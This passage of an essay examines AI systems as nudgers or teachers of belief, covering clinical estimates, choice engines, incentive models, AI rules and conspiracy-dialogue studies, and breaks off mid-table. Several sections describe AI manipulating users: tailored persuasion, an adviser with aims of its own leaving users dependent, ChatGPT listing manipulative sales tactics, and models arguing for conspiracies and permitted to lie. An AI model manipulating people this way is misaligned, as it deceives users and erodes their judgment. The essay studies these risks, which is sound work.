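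They keep the idea of clearing an obstacle, and call a nudge "enabling" if it helps a person respond to reasons she already has. Suppose a photograph of the patient's lesions fills the top of the clinician's screen and keeps her from thinking about how rare sepsis is. An AI system that moved the photograph below the tree would have nudged her, but she would then believe the answer because of the tree.

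Enabling nudges are hard to build for the people who most need them. Researchers have often tried to reduce the spread of false news by prompting social media users to think about accuracy, which should help them use what they already know. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports mixed results from replications. One found an effect only after the researchers collected more data, and a study of American conservatives and Spanish far-right voters found none. A reminder to be accurate can't do much for people who sincerely believe the false story.

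### Respect for the person who is nudged

Grundmann leaves open whether anyone *should* nudge people into knowledge. The usual objection appeals to autonomy. Keeling (2017), in *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, raises it against Levy's nudges to reason. He grants for the sake of argument that these nudges don't bypass reasoning, but says this isn't enough, because people can be deceived through their reasoning. Suppose someone is choosing between A and B on the basis of two facts. Either fact alone would be a good reason to choose A, but together they favour B. An adviser who mentions only one of them will get her to choose A through sound reasoning, and will have deceived her.

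Keeling also considers a law that requires newspapers to print some arguments against their own political line, to make their readers more open to those arguments. He thinks this insults the readers because it treats them as people who couldn't have chosen their newspaper for good reasons. In his view, respect requires us to assume that they did, even if many didn't.

Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, rejects the newspaper example because readers who don't want the extra articles can skip them. He seems right to me, since if printing an unwelcome article insulted its readers, so would arguing with them. He agrees with the other half of the objection, that a nudge to reason can deceive, but says this is true of every way of changing minds, including argument. A critic of nudging has to show that nudges are especially suspect.

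Other philosophers have tried to say when a belief nudge is acceptable even if it does exploit a bias. Kengo Miyazono proposes two conditions, and holds that a nudge that meets both is justifiable:

- The person is more likely to form a true belief with the nudge than without it.
- She is no more likely to form an irrational belief with the nudge than without it.

His example is vaccine safety. An official can say that 999 people in 1,000 have no severe side effects or that one in 1,000 does. In experiments with people who already favoured vaccination, the positive wording produced a more positive attitude. A reader swayed by the positive wording is being irrational, but the negative wording would have swayed her too. Since the official has to word the figure somehow, the nudge adds no irrationality, and if the vaccine is safe, it brings her closer to the truth.

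The second condition would count against an AI system that filled in "sepsis unlikely" on an otherwise blank clinical form, because a blank form wouldn't have biased the clinician. The nudge might pass if a triage nurse had already written "probably sepsis" on the form, because the clinician would then have relied on somebody's note anyway. Nudging through wording may not pass as easily as Miyazono suggests, because an adviser can usually give both versions of a figure. He replies that a reader of a balanced statement would still have judged differently if the wording had been different. That is true, but a balanced statement doesn't push her in a direction that somebody chose.

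The condition about truth has a different weakness. A nudge makes a true belief more likely only if the nudger is right, and the person being nudged cannot tell whether that is so. An official who is wrong about a vaccine will be as confident as one who is right that his wording meets the condition.

### Would it work as well for a falsehood?

This weakness suggests an answer to Levy's challenge to say what is especially suspect about nudges. People can use any method of persuasion to promote a falsehood, but some methods work as well for falsehoods as for truths. Alicia's photographs would have made an innocent man look just as guilty. Grundmann accepts that people can frame true and false claims alike, which is why he has to build Alicia's honesty into the method. Someone who asks a person to check a calculation, however, takes a greater risk if the calculation is wrong.

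The difference can be put in numbers. Let *t* be the share of people who accept a claim when it is true and *f* the share who accept it when it is false. By the same rule that gave the probability of sepsis:

odds that an accepted claim is true = odds that the adviser is right × (*t* ÷ *f*)

If *t* and *f* are equal, the fraction is 1, and a belief someone has accepted is exactly as trustworthy as the adviser, because her own judgment has contributed nothing. If *t* is larger than *f*, she filters out some of the adviser's mistakes. In the invented comparison of clinicians, *t* and *f* were both 80 percent for the nudge. For showing the working, *t* was 50 percent and *f* was 10 percent, which multiplies the odds by five.

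Seeing the working helps less when the mistake is in the inputs, as when the system builds its tree from the wrong patients. Suppose that a clinician accepts half of all estimates whose mistakes she can't see, just as she accepts half of the correct ones. The benefit then depends on where the system's mistakes are:

| | *t* | *f* | Accepted estimates that are true, system right 60% of the time | Accepted estimates that are true, system right 90% of the time |
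|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nudge** | 80% | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| **Working shown, all mistakes visible** | 50% | 10% | 88% | 98% |
| **Working shown, half of mistakes hidden in the inputs** | 50% | 30% | 71% | 94% |
| **Working shown, all mistakes hidden in the inputs** | 50% | 50% | 60% | 90% |

In the last row, showing the working protects her no better than the nudge does. It may be worse in practice, because a clinician who has followed each step is likely to feel surer of the result. An adviser who wanted to mislead her would try to create this case by putting the falsehood where she couldn't check it. The asymmetry therefore holds for methods that let a person find mistakes, not for boosts as such. A tree does that only if she can also see the records or compare the base rate with another source.

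Some nudges do better than the first row. If the system filled in "sepsis unlikely" for a patient who was clearly dying of sepsis, the clinician would overwrite the entry. A belief nudge leaves her able to revise the belief, and obvious errors will prompt her to do so. But an adviser's ordinary mistakes are not obvious, and she can't correct a mistake she has no reason to suspect.

Levy's messengers also do better. A Republican is more likely to confirm something awkward for his party when it is true, since he would gladly have denied it otherwise. That makes *t* larger than *f* even if nobody checks a calculation. But this holds only if nobody went looking for him, because a campaign that searches long enough among so many Republicans can find one who will say nearly anything. An AI system can search faster than any campaign, so a user who is shown one such messenger should want to know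 how many others disagreed.

The remark about the clinician's colleagues has a similar flaw. If they accepted last month's estimates because the form came pre-filled, they would have accepted wrong estimates as readily as right ones. Their agreement is then no evidence about this patient or the system's record. Each clinician who accepted an estimate because of a nudge would also be counted in the evidence used to nudge the next.

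This is also why it isn't enough for people to respond sensibly to the cues around them. In *Response to Commentators*, a reply to critics of his book *Bad Beliefs*, Levy accepts that a person surrounded by trusted authorities who teach a white supremacist ideology may be rational to believe it, which he calls a bullet he is willing to bite. If he is right, someone can reasonably trust the right kind of source and still be led badly wrong, and she needs something she can check for herself to correct the mistake.

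The argument gives no reason to refuse a nudge from an adviser with a known and nearly perfect record, and it doesn't help the half of the clinicians who saw a correct tree and rejected it.

### One unwelcome finding, three replies

The prompt to reflect in a nudge plus might reach some of that half while leaving them able to check. Suppose the figures about handgun bans were real and the first column counted the cities where crime fell. A city councillor who campaigned for a ban sees that crime fell in 223 cities that had one, and she asks an AI system to help her announce that bans work. The system can detect that she has misread the table.

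To nudge her, the system might reply, "Crime was over 50 percent more likely to rise in cities with a ban. Many supporters of gun control have changed their minds after seeing these figures." The first sentence is true, since crime rose in 75 of 298 cities with a ban and 21 of 128 without, or 25 percent compared with 16 percent. Even if the second is also true, the reply tries to persuade her by stating the difference in the more alarming way and telling her that others on her side have changed their minds. It gives her nothing to check, and the system could have written the same two sentences if it had misread the table.

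As a boost, the system's message might be: "There are more than twice as many cities with a ban in this table, so compare shares instead of totals. Crime fell in 223 of 298 cities with a ban and in 107 of 128 without. What percentage is each? Cities where crime is already rising may be more likely to pass a ban, so the table can't settle whether bans work." She can work out that the shares are 75 and 84 percent, and she learns a method she can use on the next table. But she has an announcement to write and may not bother to divide. If she does, the point about rising crime gives her a respectable reason to ignore the result. It is a good reason and the system has to mention it, but she probably wouldn't have looked for it if the shares had favored bans.

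The nudge plus could be: "Crime fell in 75 percent of the cities with a ban (223 of 298) and 84 percent of those without (107 of 128). Cities where crime is rising may be more likely to pass a ban, so this doesn't prove that bans fail. Before you decide how much weight to give the table, suppose the two percentages had been the other way round. Would you have trusted it then?"

The nudge here is modest. The system puts the conclusion first, so that the councillor gets it even if she reads no further, and chooses a question that she would probably not have asked herself. The question deals with motivation, which the boost does not address. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a very similar question in 1984, when they asked people with strong views on capital punishment whether they would have judged a study in the same way if it had come out on the other side. This reduced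 the bias, and it worked better than telling people to be fair and impartial. The experiment comes from a period when psychologists often used small samples, so an adviser shouldn't expect too much from the question, though it takes only one sentence to ask.

The prompt has to give people something to check. "Are you comfortable with this conclusion?" also asks for reflection, but a councillor who dislikes the conclusion will answer no without having had anything to check. Reflection doesn't always lead people towards the better answer, as the G7 study of vaccination defaults found. *Thinking about default enrollment lowers vaccination intentions and public support* describes the wider difficulty as a possible trade-off between transparency and citizens' welfare. This trade-off is easier to accept on a question of fact. If a prompt leads some people to reject a true claim but many more to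 reject a false one, the people who still believe a claim after the prompt have better grounds for it.

Because the nudge plus includes the counts, the councillor could use a calculator to catch the mistake if the system had swapped the two percentages. She is more likely to check when the result annoys her, and so more likely to miss mistakes in a table that agrees with her. The adviser should therefore ask her to think again when the figures indicate that her ban worked, as well as when they indicate that it didn't.

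## AI as a choice architect, and advisers with goals of their own

The councillor's AI system wrote its reply for her alone, choosing a question that suited her politics, and it could have answered her if she had objected. A cafeteria director can't tailor the display to each person or answer each objection, because she sets out one counter for everybody.

### What changes when an AI does the nudging

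Most nudges that researchers have tested, such as a pension form or a poster, are the same for everyone. An AI system can vary a nudge from person to person, which makes it stronger. Suppose one wording of a claim sways 30 people in 100 and another wording sways a different 30. A leaflet has to use one wording, so it sways 30. A system that can predict who responds to which wording sways 60. To do this, the system needs only information about its users, and people give a chat assistant plenty of that when they ask questions.

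Conversation also lets the system try a different approach if a clinician replies that the number looks wrong. If each attempt persuades one in five of the clinicians who are still unconvinced, five attempts will persuade 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, of all the clinicians who were unconvinced at the start. The series as a whole is therefore not easy to ignore, even if each message is, as the definition of a nudge requires.

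Conversation can also help the user, because she can question an AI system but not a cafeteria layout. She can ask why the system put one figure first, how the figure would sound if it were framed the opposite way, or where the records are. How much this helps depends on whether the answers are honest.

Even a small effect matters when it reaches many people. The trials by American nudge units moved behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average. If ten million people put the same question to one AI system, an effect of that size would change what 140,000 of them decide. A doctor who habitually overstates a risk misleads only her own patients, and a colleague may understate it, whereas a widely used AI system repeats the same slant in every conversation.

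Randomising the order of options, the remedy for ballots, works less well for AI advice. A system can shuffle a list of three treatments, but in a paragraph of advice it has to mention either the benefits or the side effects first. It also has to choose a wording for a 47 percent chance, such as "slightly less likely than not" or "close to even". Giving both wordings helps, though a reader who stops halfway will see only one. Some influence is therefore unavoidable, as defenders of nudging say. But developers can decide whether to train a system to pick the wording that influences people most, and a user can't tell from a single answer whether a system was trained this way.

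### Choice engines

In *Brave New World*, Sunstein (2024) regards personalisation as the great promise of AI, because nudges that treat everyone alike often reach the wrong people. He cites evidence that calorie labels have a larger effect on people without self-control problems than on people with them. The same is true of graphic warnings on sugary drinks, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. Some households would pay to stop receiving reports on their energy use. A label can therefore improve the average diet while annoying people who already ate well and shaming those who didn't.

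His alternative is a choice engine, a tool that asks people about themselves and what they want, then recommends one or more options. Someone might ask for a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours. A choice engine doesn't have to use AI, but AI lets it take account of far more about the person.

A choice engine becomes paternalistic when it corrects what a user would otherwise have chosen. Sunstein's main example is buying a car. He cites Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, who found that buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equivalent to only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. Suppose an efficient car costs $2,000 more than another but saves $5,000 in fuel, in today's money. Such a buyer values the saving at $800 to $1,950, so she turns the car down and ends up $3,000 worse off. An engine could list the efficient car as the best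 for her, show when each cost falls due, and keep the other cars on the list. It could also count the harm that a car's emissions do to other people, either by default or only if she asks.

Sunstein describes moderately paternalistic choice engines that would put obstacles in the way of a bad choice, such as extra clicks or an "are you sure?" prompt, and highly paternalistic ones that would forbid it.

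The liberal case for choice engines starts from John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly because individuals know their own circumstances better than officials do. Sunstein (2026) argues in *Liberal AI* that an engine can respect that freedom because it fits its advice to one person and leaves the decision to her, and that it can also make up for her lack of information and her biases. He thinks the law might authorise such engines or even require them.

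Sunstein warns that a choice engine that knows only a person's age and income may be as crude as a label. It may have biases, including human ones, which researchers have already found in language models. Its designers may also care more about the user's money than her welfare. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of his book *Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) warns that choice engines might be deceptive and calls for legal safeguards. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and it gave him ten techniques. They included showing much more expensive cars first, quoting the monthly payment instead of the price, and adding a slightly more expensive but less attractive car to make the target look like good value. ChatGPT added some remarks about ethics, but Sunstein notes that a seller could ignore them.

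The safeguards he has in mind include updated consumer protection law, restrictions on hidden fees, and limits on offering options clearly worse than others on the list. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), he also discussed the case for a right not to be manipulated.

The car example works only if the buyer is making a mistake, and Sunstein concedes that the evidence for this is mixed. Buyers adjust their choice of car when petrol prices change, which suggests they pay attention to fuel costs. When researchers carefully informed buyers about fuel costs, the buyers chose the same cars as before. Perhaps present bias persists despite good information, or perhaps they preferred those cars. A choice engine that can't distinguish present bias from preference will sometimes treat a preference as a mistake.

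This difficulty shrinks on questions of fact, but the designers' motives remain a problem on any question.

### Judgment that nobody uses

Brendan McCord objects to choice engines even when they are honest and accurate. In his 2026 reply to *Liberal AI*, Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, he argues that Sunstein takes up only half of Mill's view. Mill said that people usually know their own interests best, but also that perception and judgment, like muscles, improve only with use. On that view, choosing is valuable partly because it improves the chooser's perception and judgment.

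McCord imagines a woman who buys the car that a recommendation engine suggests. She may well get a better car than she would have picked herself, but she hasn't weighed price against comfort or asked what she cares about. Doing this once hardly matters. If she makes every important decision this way for ten years, she will still be free to reject the advice, but she will have lost much of her ability to judge when she should. The freedom to opt out, which libertarian paternalists treat as the main protection, will then do little to protect her.

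McCord adds that the process reinforces itself. The better the engine does compared with its user, the more sensible it is for her to defer to it, but the more she defers, the less she practises and the further she falls behind. He fears that people who already deliberate well will use engines as tools while others hand over their decisions. He also cites early studies of skill loss among students and programmers, though whether people lose skill is a separate question from whether the loss would be bad.

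McCord's argument is too broad if it applies to every skill. People stopped navigating by the stars, and few of them regret it. A driver who relies on a good mechanic hasn't lost her freedom, and she has more time for decisions she cares about. McCord needs to explain why judgment is different from a skill like changing a gearbox.

He offers one that seems right to me. Someone used to deferring to a good engine will struggle to notice when it turns bad, because she accepts good and bad advice out of the same habit. A bad mechanic's customer has some protection, since the car breaks down. But a clinician who has stopped estimating probabilities herself may go a long time without noticing that the system's estimates have drifted, because many patients recover whatever diagnosis she writes down. So she most needs to keep the skills that let her catch mistakes, which are fewer and more specific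 than judgment in general. She could let the system do all the arithmetic and still check its base rate against the clinic's records every few months.

McCord's other objection is about who decides what counts as a bias. Sunstein wants engines to steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias, but McCord thinks the engine itself will necessarily define bias. If it treats a user's love of fast cars as impatience, it will steer her away from them. She may feel that she is becoming more rational when she is only becoming more like the engine's model of her. He calls this "constitutional drift".

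"Necessarily" is too strong, because an engine could ask her whether speed matters to her and accept her answer. On questions of fact, the objection applies mainly to the choice of which facts to mention, as with breast screening.

### Asking instead of steering

Philipp Koralus, an Oxford philosopher, shares McCord's worry and proposes a different kind of system in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*. He thinks personalisation defeats the safeguards Sunstein relies on. If one shopper sees a warning about sugar and her neighbour doesn't, they have no common experience to complain about. If everyone gets a different nudge, all they share may be a notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which Koralus expects to be about as useful as a cookie banner. In Bovens's terms, the notice provides type transparency without token transparency.

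He also asks whom the system works for. A health agency may put a gruesome picture on a bottle of soda, but hardly anyone would buy an assistant that showed them pictures they disliked. So personalised versions of many existing nudges make sense only if somebody other than the user controls the system. A central system that steers millions of decisions also relies on one model of how the world works. People who see only the options that the model ranks highly are less likely to discover that it is out of date. Such a system also gives advertisers a single target to exploit, much as companies now pay for better placement in search results.

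Koralus's alternative takes its method from philosophy teaching. Suppose someone thinks knowledge is true belief with good grounds. A teacher asks whether a man who reads the right time from a stopped watch knows what time it is. Most people say no and give up the theory. Although the teacher prompted the change of mind, Koralus says it is still their own, because they would have reached it whoever had asked.

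He calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for a question. A person's judgment is in equilibrium if it would stay the same whichever relevant questions she considered. His example is a hungry man in a hurry who usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. If he stopped to think, he would probably order the same thing. But a banner showing what is most popular in his area makes him worry about missing out, and he orders something he wouldn't have chosen after thinking about it. The banner is accurate and easy to ignore, but it has taken his judgment out of equilibrium.

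By this standard, the clinician's first guess was not in equilibrium, because asking how many walk-in patients have sepsis would have changed it. The standard allows more influence than it may seem to, because Koralus doesn't require people to have actually considered the questions. Someone who stocks her fridge carefully can eat whatever is in it without further thought, since her choice would hold up if she did think about it. Similarly, a clinician who leaves a correct "sepsis unlikely" in place could be in equilibrium, but only if she could defend the entry when a colleague pointed to the fever and the lesions. If she could say only that the form came that way, she would probably change it back.

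Questions can steer people as effectively as defaults can. Asking a clinician "Would you want to tell his family that you had missed it?" would push her towards treating sepsis whatever the numbers were. Koralus accepts this, and says that the system must itself be trying to find the truth and that a tutor's own view will guide which questions the student hears. The student is still free to answer them differently. Unlike the question about the family, "How many of last year's walk-in patients had sepsis?" has an answer in the records. This difference matters for a clinician because, if the system is wrong about the base rate, asking her to look it up will expose the mistake.

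This method suits questions on which thoughtful people may disagree, such as whether to have screening. It suits the sepsis estimate less well, because a clinician with a feverish patient will not want to work towards a figure the system already has. The system could instead give the estimate at once and then ask the one question that would show whether the estimate was wrong.

Koralus also wants users to own and control their systems, keep their conversations private, and be able to choose among competing systems. These conditions matter because his proposal works only if the people who build the system want its users to think for themselves, and a company with other goals may have a reason not to want that.

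### Why an adviser might leave a bias in place

In *Nudge versus Boost*, Hertwig and Ryall use an economic model to work out when an adviser whose goals differ from those of the person it advises would choose not to boost. They call the adviser the policymaker and the person being advised the decision maker. The policymaker could be a government, a company that runs an AI system or, by the same logic, an AI system whose training has left it with aims of its own.

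The players meet repeatedly, and each round goes as follows:

1. The decision maker faces two possible actions, one of which is better for him. The policymaker also wants one of the two, and it may not be the same one.
2. Both players see a clue, such as a medical test result, that makes one action more likely to be the better one.
3. The policymaker does nothing, nudges or boosts. A nudge makes the decision maker act as though he had seen a different clue. A boost costs nothing, removes his bias at once and for good, and makes later nudges useless.
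4. The decision maker picks the action that seems better to him. If nobody has boosted him, he misreads the clue because of his bias, and experience never cures him.
5. Each player scores +1 if the action was the one that suited him or her, and −1 if it wasn't.

If the policymaker and the decision maker meet only once, boosting always gives the decision maker the best chance of success, and the policymaker is willing to boost whenever she wants what an unbiased person would choose.

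Repeating the game changes this, because the policymaker can't nudge a person she has already boosted. Suppose that nudges always work and that the two players' goals agree after one clue and conflict after the other. When their goals agree, nudging and boosting lead to the same action, so she loses nothing by nudging. When their goals conflict, a nudge gets her what she wants, but a boosted person would refuse. She therefore never boosts, even in rounds where both players want the same thing. Hertwig and Ryall say that nudging has "option value" because, like a financial option, it keeps a future opportunity open.

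Their medical example shows how much the decision maker can lose. An elderly man has symptoms that mean colon cancer in 5 percent of cases and colitis, a bowel inflammation, in the other 95 percent. A test identifies either disease correctly 90 percent of the time. If it indicates cancer, the chance that he has cancer is 32 percent (0.045 ÷ 0.14), but he neglects the base rate and believes it is 90 percent. He wants conventional medicine for cancer and natural remedies for colitis. The policymaker mostly wants the reverse, because drugs work well against colitis, while cancer treatment at his age is costly and adds little life. Judged by his own preferences, the man chooses correctly 90 percent of the time if nobody intervenes, 95 percent if he is boosted and only 10 percent if the policymaker nudges him.

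The model in this example weights both kinds of mistake equally, so it implies that an unbiased man with a 32 percent chance of cancer should decline treatment. Most patients would disagree, just as a clinician may sensibly treat suspected sepsis when its probability is well under 50 percent. Weighting the mistakes unequally would change which action is best for him, but not the policymaker's reason to keep her power to nudge.

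A simpler example, with numbers that are invented and not Hertwig and Ryall's, brings this closer to AI. Suppose that a company supplies a clinic's AI system and also sells a rapid test for sepsis. For each patient, the clinician decides whether to order the test. Usually the company wants her to decide as a well-informed clinician would, because that keeps the clinic satisfied. Sometimes it wants to sell a test that she doesn't need. It scores +1 whenever she does what it wants and −1 whenever she doesn't. Over 100 patients, ignoring any preference for early gains over later ones, it scores:

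| Cases where the goals conflict | Cases where nudges work | Company's score if it never boosts | Company's score if it boosts at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 100 | 98 |
| 20 | All | 100 | 60 |
| 20 | Only where the goals conflict | −60 | 60 |
| 80 | Only where the goals conflict | 60 | −60 |

In the first two rows, the company never boosts. In the third row, she ignores its nudges whenever their goals match, and her bias leads her to the wrong choice in those cases. The company then loses 80 points and gains 20, so it is better off teaching her to reason properly. In the fourth row, the company loses few points from her mistakes compared with what it gains from its nudges, so it does not boost.

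In the first row, one conflict in 100 cases is enough to stop the company from boosting, but the margin is only two points. Almost any reward for teaching would reverse the decision, such as a clinic paying a little more for a system that trains its staff. The "never boosts" result assumes that the policymaker gains nothing from boosting beyond the choices that follow from it.

In another version of Hertwig and Ryall's model, the policymaker earns a bonus, such as re-election, if the decision maker is satisfied after three rounds. She still never boosts in the first round, because she can wait to see his results. In later rounds she boosts only if the bonus is large enough and his results have been poor enough to put it at risk, but not so poor that she has already lost it. If he happens to do well despite her nudges, she keeps nudging. A user who judges an AI system by results would give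 its makers the same incentive, and would get a boost only after some bad luck.

The model makes several other assumptions, and AI fits some of them better than government does:

- **Boosting is free.** Hertwig and Ryall chose this to make their result harder to reach, since a cost would only discourage boosting further. The assumption is nearly true of an AI system, but the clinician's time isn't free, so a system that doesn't teach her may simply be respecting her schedule.
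- **The policymaker is patient.** A policymaker who doesn't expect to be around for long has less reason to protect her future nudges. Hertwig and Ryall suggest that politicians facing an election may boost for this reason, since the boosted voters become "somebody else's problem". A company that hopes to keep a subscriber for ten years has the opposite incentive.
- **There is one policymaker.** The decision maker can't switch to an adviser who would teach him. With AI systems he often can, if he suspects that he needs to.
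- **The policymaker knows the facts.** In an extension, she may have biases of her own. If she neglects base rates exactly as he does, she sees nothing to correct and leaves him alone. An AI system that had learned the error from human writing could fail its users in this way without any conflict of interest.

The model is theoretical, so it can't show that companies behave like this. It does show that a good record in cases where the company and the user share an interest is weak evidence of good intentions, because a company that wanted to keep its power to nudge would also behave well in those cases. Users learn more from how the system behaves when good advice would hurt the company, such as whether it ever tells a clinician that she doesn't need the test.

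### Six questions about an AI adviser

A user who can't see a company's motives may still want to know whether to accept its nudges. Herzog and Hertwig offer policymakers six questions for deciding whether to nudge, and regard nudging as questionable if the answer to any of them is yes. They had governments in mind. For an AI system that advises on facts, the answers would be roughly these:

| Question | Answer for an AI adviser on facts |
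|---|---|
| Is it uncertain what people's goals are? | Mostly no, since people who ask for a fact want an accurate one. Yes, when the system has to choose which facts matter to them. |
| Do people's goals differ widely or conflict? | Yes, for choices such as screening. The system can ask each person, as a leaflet can't. |
| Do the nudges have to be hidden to work? | Mostly no for defaults, which still work when people know about them. More likely yes for a slanted description of a risk. |
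| Could the choice architect be less than benevolent? | Yes, and the user will find it hard to tell. |
| Can private companies create harmful choice architectures? | Yes, and private companies build most AI advisers. |
| Is the aim a general and lasting change in behaviour? | Yes for a clinician who will see similar patients next week. No for someone with a single question. |

AI advisers clearly fail on this list, but so would nearly everything else. The answer to the question about private companies is yes for any nudge, because companies can build harmful choice architectures for food, phones and pensions. Applied strictly, the list would also count against a hospital that sends patients appointment reminders. It is more useful as a set of things to look into than as a pass-or-fail test for advisers.

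It is more useful to ask whether a nudge is hidden and whether the behaviour needs to last. Suppose a tourist asks an AI system whether the tap water is safe, and it puts "yes" in bold at the top. She can see the emphasis and doesn't need to become an expert on water. The clinician needs a skill she can use again, and the remark about her colleagues might stop working if the system told her that a pre-filled form had produced their agreement. The same company could therefore reasonably nudge the tourist but not the clinician.

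The question about benevolence is the hardest for an outsider to answer. Personalisation doesn't help, because a system that learns what each user wants also learns how to sway her. Hertwig and Ryall's result suggests looking at what the adviser gains if the user stays dependent. A supplier that earns money each time clinicians order a test has a reason to keep them ignorant, even if nobody at the company has thought of it that way, whereas a supplier that the clinic pays a fixed fee for accurate estimates has little reason to do so.

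### What the rules require

Rules for AI systems could follow the nudge model or the boost model. A disclosure test, like the publicity principle, limits nudges, while a duty to support independent thinking requires something closer to a boost.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models contains both. Anthropic asks the models to treat influence they would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. This test is stricter than the publicity principle in that it applies to each conversation rather than to a general policy, but weaker in that the model applies it to itself. A model that had sincerely misread the records would pass the test, because it would be comfortable disclosing how it had persuaded the clinician.

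Anthropic also asks its models to encourage independent thinking over reliance on them, partly because a system that talks to so many people could have an outsized effect on society by nudging them all towards its own views. It makes an exception for reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming. This answers part of McCord's complaint, because it lets people decide which skills to keep. A clinician might happily give up the arithmetic but want to keep checking base rates. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and the company says some of its specialised ones don't fully fit it.

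OpenAI took a different approach in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It told models never to steer users to pursue an agenda of the models' own, and it counted selective emphasis and leaving out relevant facts as ways of steering. That rule would cover cases like the abstinence-only course and the screening leaflet, which can steer people in these ways even if every statement in them is true. OpenAI has revised the document several times since.

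The legal limit on influence in the European Union's AI Act is much looser. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The article also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way.

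Article 5 contains no disclosure test and no duty to support independent thinking. The European Commission's guidelines do treat openness and respect for a person's autonomy as signs of lawful persuasion, which brings the guidelines closer to the tests for nudges. Still, a pre-filled "sepsis unlikely" entry would almost certainly be legal, since the clinician can see it and the estimate is right. Steering someone to a false belief would also seem to be legal if she made no harmful decision because of it.

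The article also doesn't cover the company in Hertwig and Ryall's model. That company needn't lie to the clinician or hide anything from her. It only fails to teach her about base rates, and a law against manipulation hardly applies to that omission. Anthropic's request that its models encourage independent thinking does cover it, but that is a company's rule for its own products, and the company can change it.

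## What conversations with AI change, and what they leave behind

A company can ask its models to encourage independent thinking, as Anthropic does, but it takes an experiment to find out whether people think better on their own after talking to them. The experiment has to measure both whether a person still believes, some weeks later, what the system told her and how well she judges a new case without its help. Many of the best-known experiments measured only whether the belief lasted.

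### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Much of the research builds on Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. They gave the answers to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo and told it to talk each person out of the theory. The conversations had three rounds and took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the same model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

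Participants rated their belief in their theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the first study, with 774 participants, belief fell 16.8 points further among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. Of the people who discussed their theory, 27 percent ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. A second, larger study found a difference of 12.3 points. The change in the first study had not faded when the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months.

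These are large effects for beliefs that many psychologists thought evidence could hardly change. Costello and colleagues suspect that earlier corrections failed because they were too general. Two people may both think that the government planned the September 11 attacks, one because of the way a building fell and the other because of who profited, and a leaflet about one of those reasons won't address the other. A conversation can address whatever reason the person gives. Belief fell even among people who rated their theory as extremely important to their view of the world, though only by about 6 points. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, have since had success with the same method on some of the oldest conspiracy theories.

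The participants were paid volunteers, and Costello and colleagues doubt that many committed believers would start such a conversation themselves.

The effect lasted two months after the help stopped, so it looks like a boost by the reversibility criterion. But the researchers did not test whether anyone had become better at weighing evidence. The closest they came was to measure belief in 15 other popular conspiracy theories, which fell by about 3 points on average after the conversation and rose by 1.6 in the control group. All 15 theories are false, so a person who had started to dismiss every conspiracy theory would have scored as well as one who had learned to tell good evidence from bad. A person with better judgment should still believe in real conspiracies, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments on mind control.

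A few participants (1.2 percent) named a conspiracy that was real. Their belief in it rose slightly on average after the conversation, although there were far too few of them to be sure of the direction. This is a point in favour of the model, which had been instructed to argue against every theory, but it doesn't show whether participants could themselves tell real conspiracies from false ones.

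### What did the persuading

The model could have changed people's minds with its evidence, with its sympathetic manner, or because people take a machine to be neutral. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the facts*, tested these explanations with eight versions of the experiment on 1,297 people. The effect persisted when the researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds, when they asked people to debate it, and when the model offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the model had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

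Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether it matters who people think they are talking to. Their 955 participants held either a conspiracy theory or some other belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. The researchers told some that they would be talking to an AI and others that they would be talking to an expert, but everyone talked to the same model. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs, whichever they were told. In comments afterwards, 45 percent of the "expert" group clearly thought the expert was human and 21 percent suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

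Newer work suggests that the messenger matters somewhat more than this. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that people who had reason to think a chatbot was politically biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to talk to one again. This roughly fits Neil Levy's view that people sensibly judge informants by their apparent goodwill. Good evidence is more persuasive from some sources than from others, but a source with no evidence seems not to persuade people at all.

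Piedrahita and Vermaire define a belief nudge as an influence whose effect the strength of the reasons doesn't explain. By that definition, these conversations don't seem to have been nudges, because their effect vanished when the reasons were removed. Announcing the aim of the conversation did not weaken the effect, so a designer could state the purpose at the top of the screen and satisfy both the publicity principle and Bovens's demand that people be able to notice each attempt to influence them.

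### The same method works for falsehoods

A person can respond to reasons and still be misled if the reasons are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Some then talked to a model instructed to argue against the theory, and others to one instructed to argue for it. In most versions the model was allowed to lie. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

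The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100:

| | Model argued against the theory | Model argued for the theory |
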